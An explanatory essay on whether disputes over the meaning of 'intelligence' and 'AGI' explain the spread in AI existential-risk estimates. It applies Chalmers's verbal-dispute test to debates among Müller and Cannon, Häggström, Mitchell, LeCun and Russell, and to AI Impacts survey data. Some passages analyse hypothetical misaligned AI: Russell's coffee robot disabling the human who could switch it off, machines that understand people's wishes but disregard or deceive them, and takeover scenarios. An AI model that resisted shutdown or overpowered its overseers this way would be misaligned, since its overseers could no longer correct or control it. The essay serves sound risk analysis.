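# Whether Disagreement About the Meaning of Intelligence Explains Disagreement About AI Risk

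## What a disagreement about definitions is, and how to test whether it matters

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some writers also count a permanent loss of human control, even if everybody survives. People who follow the subject often summarize their view with a risk estimate, the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by some date. In conversation, this is usually called p(doom).

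*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) quotes estimates of P(doom) that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award) to 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), includes several estimates between these. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems to make forecasts, puts the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent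 by 2050.

One explanation for the spread is that these people mean different things by "intelligence" or "superintelligence". Someone who pictures a machine that only answers questions will judge the danger of "superintelligent AI" very differently from someone who pictures one that competes with humans to pursue its own goals, yet the two may agree about what each machine would do. Some critics go further and argue that the standard case for worry conflates two senses of "intelligence".

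If the explanation is right, much of the dispute is definitional, meaning that people use a word in different senses and would agree on some or all of the facts if they replaced it. In a substantive disagreement, people expect different things to happen whatever words they use. The distinction matters in practice because a committee can agree on a glossary in an afternoon, while learning whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves may take decades.

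### Intelligence, superintelligence and AGI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the best-known technical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gives it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In the formal version, an agent's score is a weighted sum of its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent that wins at chess and fails at everything else scores poorly. The definition leaves open which goals the agent pursues. It doesn't require consciousness, and it requires common sense only so far as that helps the agent succeed.

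Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 other definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares several leading definitions. Some are close to their own, such as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Others differ in important ways. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, whereas Legg and Hutter call the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong".

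The usual reference for superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that the breadth is essential, because a chess program already far exceeds humans in one narrow domain and nobody calls it superintelligent. In this sense, a superintelligent AI is one that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work.

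Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has the least settled meaning of these terms. Roughly, it means AI as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI, defines it in economic terms in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy, which Bostrom's does not mention. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI's definition alongside a 1997 definition based on usefulness in industrial and military operations and a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme with five levels of AGI.

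The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers dispute what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means and whether it means anything coherent. Usage was still inconsistent two years later. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade. In September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Four academics had meanwhile argued in a *Nature* commentary that AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The philosophy site Daily Nous discussed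 the commentary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

The confusion over words is real, but it may not explain the spread of risk estimates, because people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about many other things.

### The rival explanations

Timelines are expectations about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Someone who expects powerful AI in three years sees far less time for safety research or new laws than someone who expects it in sixty. Loose wording can make timelines hard to compare. At the meeting in Davos where Hassabis gave even odds of AGI within the decade, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted "Nobel-level" research by AI in several fields within two years. It's hard to tell how much the two men disagree without knowing whether Nobel-level research would count as AGI for Hassabis.

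Agency means pursuing goals through one's own plans rather than serving as a tool. A route planner finds the quickest way to the airport and then stops. An agent that wants its passenger on the plane might also rebook the flight or phone the airline. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls arguing for skepticism in early 2025 mainly on the grounds that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. Gowers now counts those early objections among the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies.

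Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an AI system reliably act as its developers intend. Two people can define superintelligence the same way and expect it at the same time, yet still differ enormously on risk because one thinks developers will catch the failures through ordinary engineering and the other thinks the first serious failure will leave no chance to try again.

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent devoted to proving theorems and one devoted to selling shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. People who accept the hypothesis see danger in a wide range of goals, while those who reject it tend to think a machine would need a specifically hostile aim to be dangerous. The hypothesis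 concerns agents, so anyone who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to apply it.

Two broader sources of disagreement remain. One is whether governments, companies and the public would notice trouble and act in time. The other is how people weigh evidence in general, especially how much they trust a chain of reasoning about an event that has never happened. This second source affects how people view superforecasters, the generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock made famous. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The first two steps amount to operationalization, which means wording a forecast precisely enough that someone can later judge it right or wrong. Harford notes that waiting is less satisfactory when the event is human extinction.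 Superforecasters earned their name on short-range questions, and people disagree about how well that record predicts their accuracy on extinction.

### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers offered a procedure for detecting arguments that turn out to be about words. He starts with a story by William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from north of the animal to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so the dispute ends once someone distinguishes the two meanings. Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because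 the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it.

Asking people to define their terms is not a reliable way to find such disputes, since people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word they use perfectly well. Chalmers's "method of elimination" avoids the problem:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
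3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was.

Chalmers applies this test to the question of whether Pluto is a planet. If the two sides can't use the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they dispute. In the dispute over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer, by contrast, people who stop using the word "murderer" still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's meaning its own label, X₁ and X₂, and then asking whether the parties disagree about anything involving X₁ or X₂.

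Many disputes are partly verbal, including one between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is highly specialized and only looks general from the inside (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. We can test how much of this dispute is verbal by restating it without the word "general". Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree, and LeCun insists that machines can outdo people at chess. Much of their quarrel is over whether to call a brain "general" if it can learn many things, but not all equally well. There is also a disagreement that doesn't depend on the word. LeCun said that language models would not get there and called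 people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", while Legg, by then at Google DeepMind, had just said that AI agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. These are different expectations about what engineers will manage to build, and agreeing on a definition would not reconcile them.

Chalmers presents the test as a heuristic, and it can fail for very basic concepts. If a language had only one moral word, banning that word would leave its speakers unable to restate a moral disagreement, even a real one. "Intelligence" doesn't look like such a case, because English has plenty of other ways to describe what a machine can do. The same sentence can also be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the AI risk debate" as a whole is verbal. A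 later philosophical paper, *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, warns that calling a careful debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, since it means accusing people who choose their words with care of arguing about nothing.

A verbal dispute can still have practical consequences. Chalmers gives contracts as an example, and the definition of AGI mattered in one. For years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the definition changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. It began with the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. A later agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, and from October 2025 an independent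 panel of experts had to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. The clause appears to have lapsed in April 2026. While it was in force, the definition of AGI could have moved a great deal of money without making any AI system more or less dangerous.

### Why a different label need not change the forecast

A little arithmetic shows how people can disagree loudly about AGI and agree completely about risk. Let A be the arrival, before some fixed date, of AI above a chosen threshold. Assume that AI causes no catastrophe unless A happens. Then:

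P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe given A)

Suppose Ana counts an AI as AGI once it can do most office work. Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance of this happening by the date in question, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Ben reserves the term for AI that beats the best humans at practically everything. Ben thinks there is a 30 percent chance of that happening by the same date, and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it does.

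Ana: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Ben: 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045

Ana and Ben both arrive at a 4.5 percent chance of catastrophe. They would seem far apart on a conference panel, since Ana calls AGI nearly certain and fairly safe, and Ben calls it unlikely and three times as dangerous. But one person could hold all four beliefs without contradiction, because any future that contains Ben's kind of AI also contains Ana's. If every catastrophe happens in a future with Ben's kind, then the 4.5 percent of futures that end in catastrophe are 15 percent of the 30 percent that contain Ben's kind, and 5 percent of the 90 percent that contain Ana's.

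An estimate of the form "if AGI arrives, the risk is x percent" depends heavily on the threshold for AGI, so two such estimates are comparable only if they use the same condition. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure of 50 percent in October 2026, assuming somebody creates superintelligence. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent has no such condition. An unconditional estimate for a fixed outcome and date should not change when somebody redefines "AGI". If Ana's estimate of this kind were 4.5 percent and Ben's were 60, they would disagree about what will happen.

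The assumption behind the formula gets harder to defend as the threshold rises. Perhaps a system well short of Ben's standard could help someone release a deadly virus. If there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in the 60 percent of futures that contain Ana's kind of AI but not Ben's, that adds 1.2 percentage points, for a total of 5.7 percent. Ben will miss those 1.2 points if he thinks only about the machines he calls AGI, but he could correct this oversight without changing his definition.

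### Three ways a definition can still move an estimate

A definition can affect a final risk estimate if it includes a claim about goals or understanding. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and warns a few lines later that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically win. This is nearly true by definition, since the definition equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals. But a system can be good at achieving whatever goals people give it without having any that it would defend against them, and a reader who infers the second from the first has assumed agency without arguing for it. LeCun resists this step: "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate."

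The same thing can happen in the reassuring direction. In a public debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on whether the quest for true AI is an existential risk, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense, and so would not be superhumanly intelligent. An essay on the debate, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, in effect applies Chalmers's test. It finds that, without the word "intelligent", Russell is talking about machines that flexibly influence the future and Mitchell about something closer to being helpful or benevolent. It concludes that they did not really disagree about whether powerful autonomous systems might be dangerous. That conclusion seems too quick. The essay says they should have debated whether machines with Russell's property but not Mitchell's pose an existential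 risk, and nothing in its account shows that they would have given the same answer. They also took opposite sides of the motion.

An argument can also switch between senses of "intelligent" midway. For example, someone might argue that AI will soon be more intelligent than people, that the more intelligent party gets its way, and that AI will therefore get its way. If "intelligent" means scoring well on tests in the first claim and achieving goals in the world in the second, both claims may be true and the conclusion still doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that whatever does well on the tests is good at getting its way. Skeptics can make the same mistake by arguing that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want, that companies are building very intelligent machines, and that those machines will therefore understand what people want. Someone who has relied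 on either kind of argument ought to revise their estimate when they notice the switch, unless they have separate evidence for the missing premise.

Finally, a definition can change which outcomes count as a catastrophe. A forecaster might give 3 percent to human extinction and another 7 percent to everyone living under the permanent control of machines. That person could truthfully give a p(doom) of 3 percent or 10 percent, depending on whether "doom" includes the second outcome. This has nothing to do with the meaning of "intelligence", although people tend to lump the two issues together when they talk casually about definitions.

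Differences in outcome and date are at least easy to check, and checking sometimes makes a disagreement look larger. Hubinger gives a probability of more than 10 percent that all humans will die within a decade. The AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook give a probability of less than 5 percent that about a billion people will die by 2050. The death of all humans would include the death of a billion, and the decade ends well before 2050, so the AI forecasters' event should have the higher probability. If both forecasts were about the same event, the gap between them would be even wider.

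### What to ask of each case

Most comparisons are less simple than that one, so researchers have tried methods such as surveys, forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Researchers use these collaborations to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's risk estimate. A definition could be a crux, in which case settling it should bring the estimates closer together.

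The evidence from any such study depends on which things it defined (the AI system, the outcome, the date, or only some of these) and on whether the participants accepted the definitions. A definition printed at the top of a questionnaire does not guarantee that everyone reads it the same way, and Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal. The most direct test of whether differences in meaning explain the disagreement is whether the gap between people's estimates closed once they were using the words in the same way.

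## Critics who argue from the meaning of intelligence

The best evidence that definitions drive risk estimates should come from critics who reject the case for worry because of what "intelligence" means. Two philosophers have made the most careful attempt. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion:

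1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be beyond their control.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the idea that intelligence and goals vary independently. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The argument needs this premise because a superintelligent machine might otherwise be highly ethical too, and losing control of it would then be less alarming.

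Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading of each, but they object that these readings give "intelligence" two different meanings. In the singularity claim, a superintelligent machine has the same kind of intelligence as a human but much more of it, across nearly every field. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses the word for skill at finding the means to a given end, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises, so they look for one meaning that would make both true.

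If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that a machine far exceeding humans in virtually every field could have just any goal and keep it. Humans can question their goals, including on ethical grounds, and they sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. The machine should also be able to question and change its goals.

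Now suppose the word means instrumental intelligence throughout. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any human and endangers nobody, because it deals with nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would win more often with extra computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has stepped outside its task and reconsidered what is relevant to it, which is characteristic of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a commander, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine seems to need the commander's kind of thinking to overpower humanity, but it would then also seem able to question whether its goal is worth pursuing.

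To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The standard argument requires the program to have four of them, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The argument seems to exclude the other ten, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this division arbitrary.

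They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They acknowledge that they may have made a mistake, and that a merely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. They don't give a probability, but anyone whose estimate rests on the two premises would have to lower it or find other support.

### Can one meaning do all the work?

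Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Häggström struggles to think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. This includes the ability to reason about ethics, since a con artist, for example, needs a good grasp of honesty.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, and leaves open how often it would. But reflection need not lead to change. A machine that wants to maximize the number of paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs a standard for deciding which goal is better. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is a bad idea. It would switch only in unusual situations, such as a more powerful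 machine promising to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it switched and threatening to destroy every paperclip if it didn't.

Häggström also doesn't think the line between the thoughts the Go program can have and those it supposedly can't is arbitrary. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the supposedly excluded thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and a superintelligent program will not believe it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program can believe it without changing what it does, because it cares only about Go.

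Häggström would mostly concede if moral truths existed independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order and is skeptical of it. But Häggström admits that the reply to Müller and Cannon is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even if the Tall Order held, humanity might not be safe. If only total pleasure mattered morally, the machine might be obliged to replace human brains with something that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

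A short calculation shows how far this could move an estimate. Let t be the probability that the Tall Order is true, and r the risk of catastrophe if it is false. Assume, generously, that there is no risk at all if it is true. Then:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − t) × r

Suppose r is 10 percent, roughly Häggström's own overall estimate for the next hundred years. Someone who gives the Tall Order even odds arrives at 5 percent. Getting down to 1 percent requires 90 percent confidence in the Tall Order, or almost 99 percent if r starts at 90 percent. Few people are that confident about a contested theory in ethics. The disagreement over the Tall Order is about what moral knowledge does to an agent, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence.

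Chalmers's test, which is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement remains, confirms this. Without the word "intelligence", the two sides can no longer disagree about whether it includes ethical reflection, but they still disagree about what would happen if a machine could plan better than every human institution and could also reflect on its own goals. Häggström expects such a machine to keep a goal that involves killing people, except in special cases. Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect that. Their main evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but this would have to happen fairly reliably to support a reassuring forecast, and many people capable of moral reflection have planned wars of conquest.

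The argument for risk also requires less than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. The argument requires only that harmful goals are reasonably likely in the machines people actually build, and how likely that is doesn't follow from either definition.

### Mitchell and the machine without common sense

In many stories of AI disaster, someone asks a machine for paperclips and it follows the request too literally. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. Mitchell objects that such a machine would have to be highly intelligent yet fail to understand a simple request. To turn the world into paperclips, it would have to foresee and defeat every attempt to stop it, which takes a detailed understanding of people. Mitchell argues that a machine with that understanding would also know that the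 person who asked for paperclips didn't want to be turned into them.

In Mitchell's argument, the definition of intelligence lowers the risk. Superhuman intelligence includes common sense, so a machine that lacks common sense is unlikely to be clever enough to outwit everybody. Müller and Cannon call the same difficulty the "singularity paradox" and cite a 2012 paper on it by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. Yampolskiy puts P(doom) at 99 percent, so taking the paradox seriously evidently doesn't commit anyone to a low estimate.

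The usual reply is that a machine could know what people want without caring about it, like Häggström's Go program. Similarly, a tax evader may fully understand what the legislature intended. Mitchell could answer that such a machine isn't truly intelligent, but that would only settle what to call it.

If both sides set aside the words "intelligent" and "common sense", they can accept that a machine able to predict what its users would approve of will not make Midas's mistake out of ignorance. The remaining question is whether machines that can make this prediction will also act on it. Mitchell's argument gives optimists some support, because developers who want a machine to follow people's intentions have an easier job if it can already represent those intentions accurately. The argument should lower the risk estimates of people who mainly fear that a machine will misunderstand what its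 users want, but it gives much less reason for a change of mind to those who fear that a machine will understand this and disregard it.

### LeCun and the word "general"

LeCun, who argued alongside Mitchell in a 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, objects to a different term, "AGI", and did so well before his quarrel with Hassabis. In a talk in Paris quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that his team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, because human intelligence is quite specialized, which makes "AGI" a misnomer.

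In December 2025, LeCun made the point more bluntly on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, and Hassabis responded on X. The Decoder reported that LeCun sees intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. Hassabis meant something different, calling the brain general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. When LeCun cited chess as proof of human limitations, Hassabis said it was amazing that humans could have invented chess at all.

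Two months later LeCun and three colleagues published a much longer version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that real people have limited time, memory and attention and can manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems, whatever a brain could do in theory. In their view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that no popular definition meets all three requirements. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no machine with finite resources could perform well in every computable environment. They reject OpenAI's partly because nobody can test a machine on an ever-growing list of jobs.

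Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly an AI learns new skills.

Some people expect AI to subjugate humanity, others expect something close to utopia, and a third camp sees AI as a normal technology. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "much of the disagreement stems less from evidence than from terminology". But they don't show that anyone's forecast changes under their new terminology, and most forecasts probably wouldn't. If SAI can learn to beat humans at any human task, it can learn to beat them at fraud, hacking, military strategy and political persuasion, so anybody who feared AGI has just as much reason to fear SAI.

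LeCun doesn't use the point about specialization to predict that AI will stay weak. When LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the difference between AMI and AGI in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun begins by saying there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, then calls the rest "a question of vocabulary". Someone who denies that general intelligence exists could accept both statements and still give any estimate of AI risk.

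Without the word "general", the quarrel over the human brain largely disappears, but two predictions remain. One is LeCun's forecast about language models. The other is Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialized systems will beat generalists given the same resources, so that the best AI for folding proteins will not be the best one for folding laundry. They want engineers to build strong specialists and combine them where necessary. This approach could matter for risk, since a collection of specialists might be easier to supervise than a single machine that does everything. Their prediction is about engineering and economics, and people could test it by comparing the two kinds of system.

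### The coffee robot

LeCun's reasons for expecting no catastrophe are mostly separate from all this. He gave a fairly complete list of them in a 2019 Facebook discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The discussion began with a conceptual claim from an article that LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance".

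Russell answered with a small mathematical model that contains no such drive. A robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the reward is 1, there is a 1 percent chance that the human will switch the robot off, and the robot otherwise always succeeds.

Leave the human alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

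Press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot does better by pressing the button if there is any chance that it will be switched off. It has no hatred or survival instinct. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, because almost any other task would give the robot the same reason to press the button.

The result depends on what the model leaves out. Zador objected that attacking humans is risky, because they retaliate. If pressing the button gives other people a 5 percent chance of stopping the robot, the robot's expected reward falls to 0.95 and it should leave the human alone. LeCun objected that designers would build in safeguards. If the objective subtracts 100 points for harming someone, pressing the button is worth −99. Russell replied to Zador that he had only described the best action in the model as he had defined it. On safeguards, he argued that people build machines with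 the wrong objective "all the time".

LeCun's list had five items:

1. Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding more safeguards later.
4. Every machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human.
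5. Given similar computing resources, a machine designed only to stop a rogue one would win every time, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Only the fifth has much to do with LeCun's view of intelligence, and even that is a claim about which machine would win a fight.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. LeCun found it unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they emerged. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes become more harmful and leave people less time to react.

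Towards the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so designers must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. LeCun wrote all of this without the word "intelligence", which more or less carried out Chalmers's test, and a large disagreement about alignment difficulty remained.

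Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might have been satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, the two sides could have had the same risk estimate and differed over how much risk is acceptable. That doesn't fit Russell very well, though, because Bengio described him as concerned that the problem might be intractable.

In 2019, LeCun could add that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By the fall of 2026, reporters were asking him about rogue AI agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed leaky sandboxes, meaning flaws in the closed environments meant to contain such agents. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he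 said at an event in Seoul on October 12 that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with suitable safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. These claims are about containment, the pace of progress and engineering practice, and someone who shared LeCun's definition of intelligence could reject all of them.

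### Talking about capabilities instead

Some AI safety researchers recommend saying "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, prefer "power". The case for "capabilities" is that "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness and human emotions, which a machine doesn't need in order to be dangerous. It is easier to dismiss a system for lacking "real understanding" than to deny that it can write a convincing lie. The word "intelligence" also makes people think of mathematics more than politics, although political skill might matter more in a struggle over control.

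In these terms, the argument for risk is that developers are on course to build AI with very broad capabilities in the next few decades, and that such AI would probably outcompete or overpower humans. This version avoids Müller and Cannon's charge of changing the meaning of a word halfway through, but it doesn't answer their question about why such an AI would keep a harmful goal.

The new vocabulary also creates a problem. A list of capabilities suggests that developers can choose each one separately, so a reader may reasonably ask why anyone would choose deception. Proponents answer that dangerous capabilities come along with useful ones, because a system that plans well and understands people has most of what it needs to deceive them. People who reject instrumental convergence, as LeCun does, are unlikely to be persuaded. But they and the proponents would at least be arguing about how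 skills develop together in AI systems, which researchers can study directly.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also blames vocabulary, but for its effect on people. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and says it was obvious that the label "artificial intelligence" would create "the hysteria we're seeing now". Researchers could test this by describing the same imaginary system to two groups, calling it "superintelligent" for the first and only listing what it can do for the second. If the first group gave a much higher probability of catastrophe, the label would be responsible, since both groups would have judged the same system.

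## The AI Impacts surveys: one population, two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research organization, has run a related experiment several times in its surveys of AI researchers. It describes human-level AI in two ways that seem nearly equivalent, randomly assigns each researcher one of the descriptions, and asks when they expect such AI to be possible.

The largest published wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of 18,459 people contacted at working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Each person saw a random selection of the questions and, on several topics, one of several wordings. Earlier waves took place in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a fourth wave from 2024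 but lists the results as "coming soon", and a review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still treats the 2023 wave as the latest large expert survey.

Opinion has moved since the 2023 survey, in which 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though that is a somewhat different question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, the institute's own panel raised its expectations of AI's impact. The 2023 dates are therefore a poor guide to what researchers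 expect now, but they can still be used to test the effect of wording, because both groups answered in the same month.

### Every task and every occupation

One group answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". The other answered questions about "full automation of labor", which is achieved when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable if "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

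Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 10 percent and 50 percent.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
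| Every occupation, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

At even odds, the occupation date came 69 years after the task date in 2023 and 104 years after it in 2022.

This is the wrong way round, because full automation of labor should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The task definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar, since "every task" covers physical as well as intellectual work. Machines that met it could do all the tasks in a surgeon's job, or in any other job. A surgeon also has to fit these tasks together, but that is itself a task, so the definition covers it.

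Different people answered the two versions, 1,714 the task version and 774 the occupation version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI, and the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

### Where seventy years might come from

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap. They point out that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the task version includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who saw the occupation version may have allowed for wars or other setbacks.

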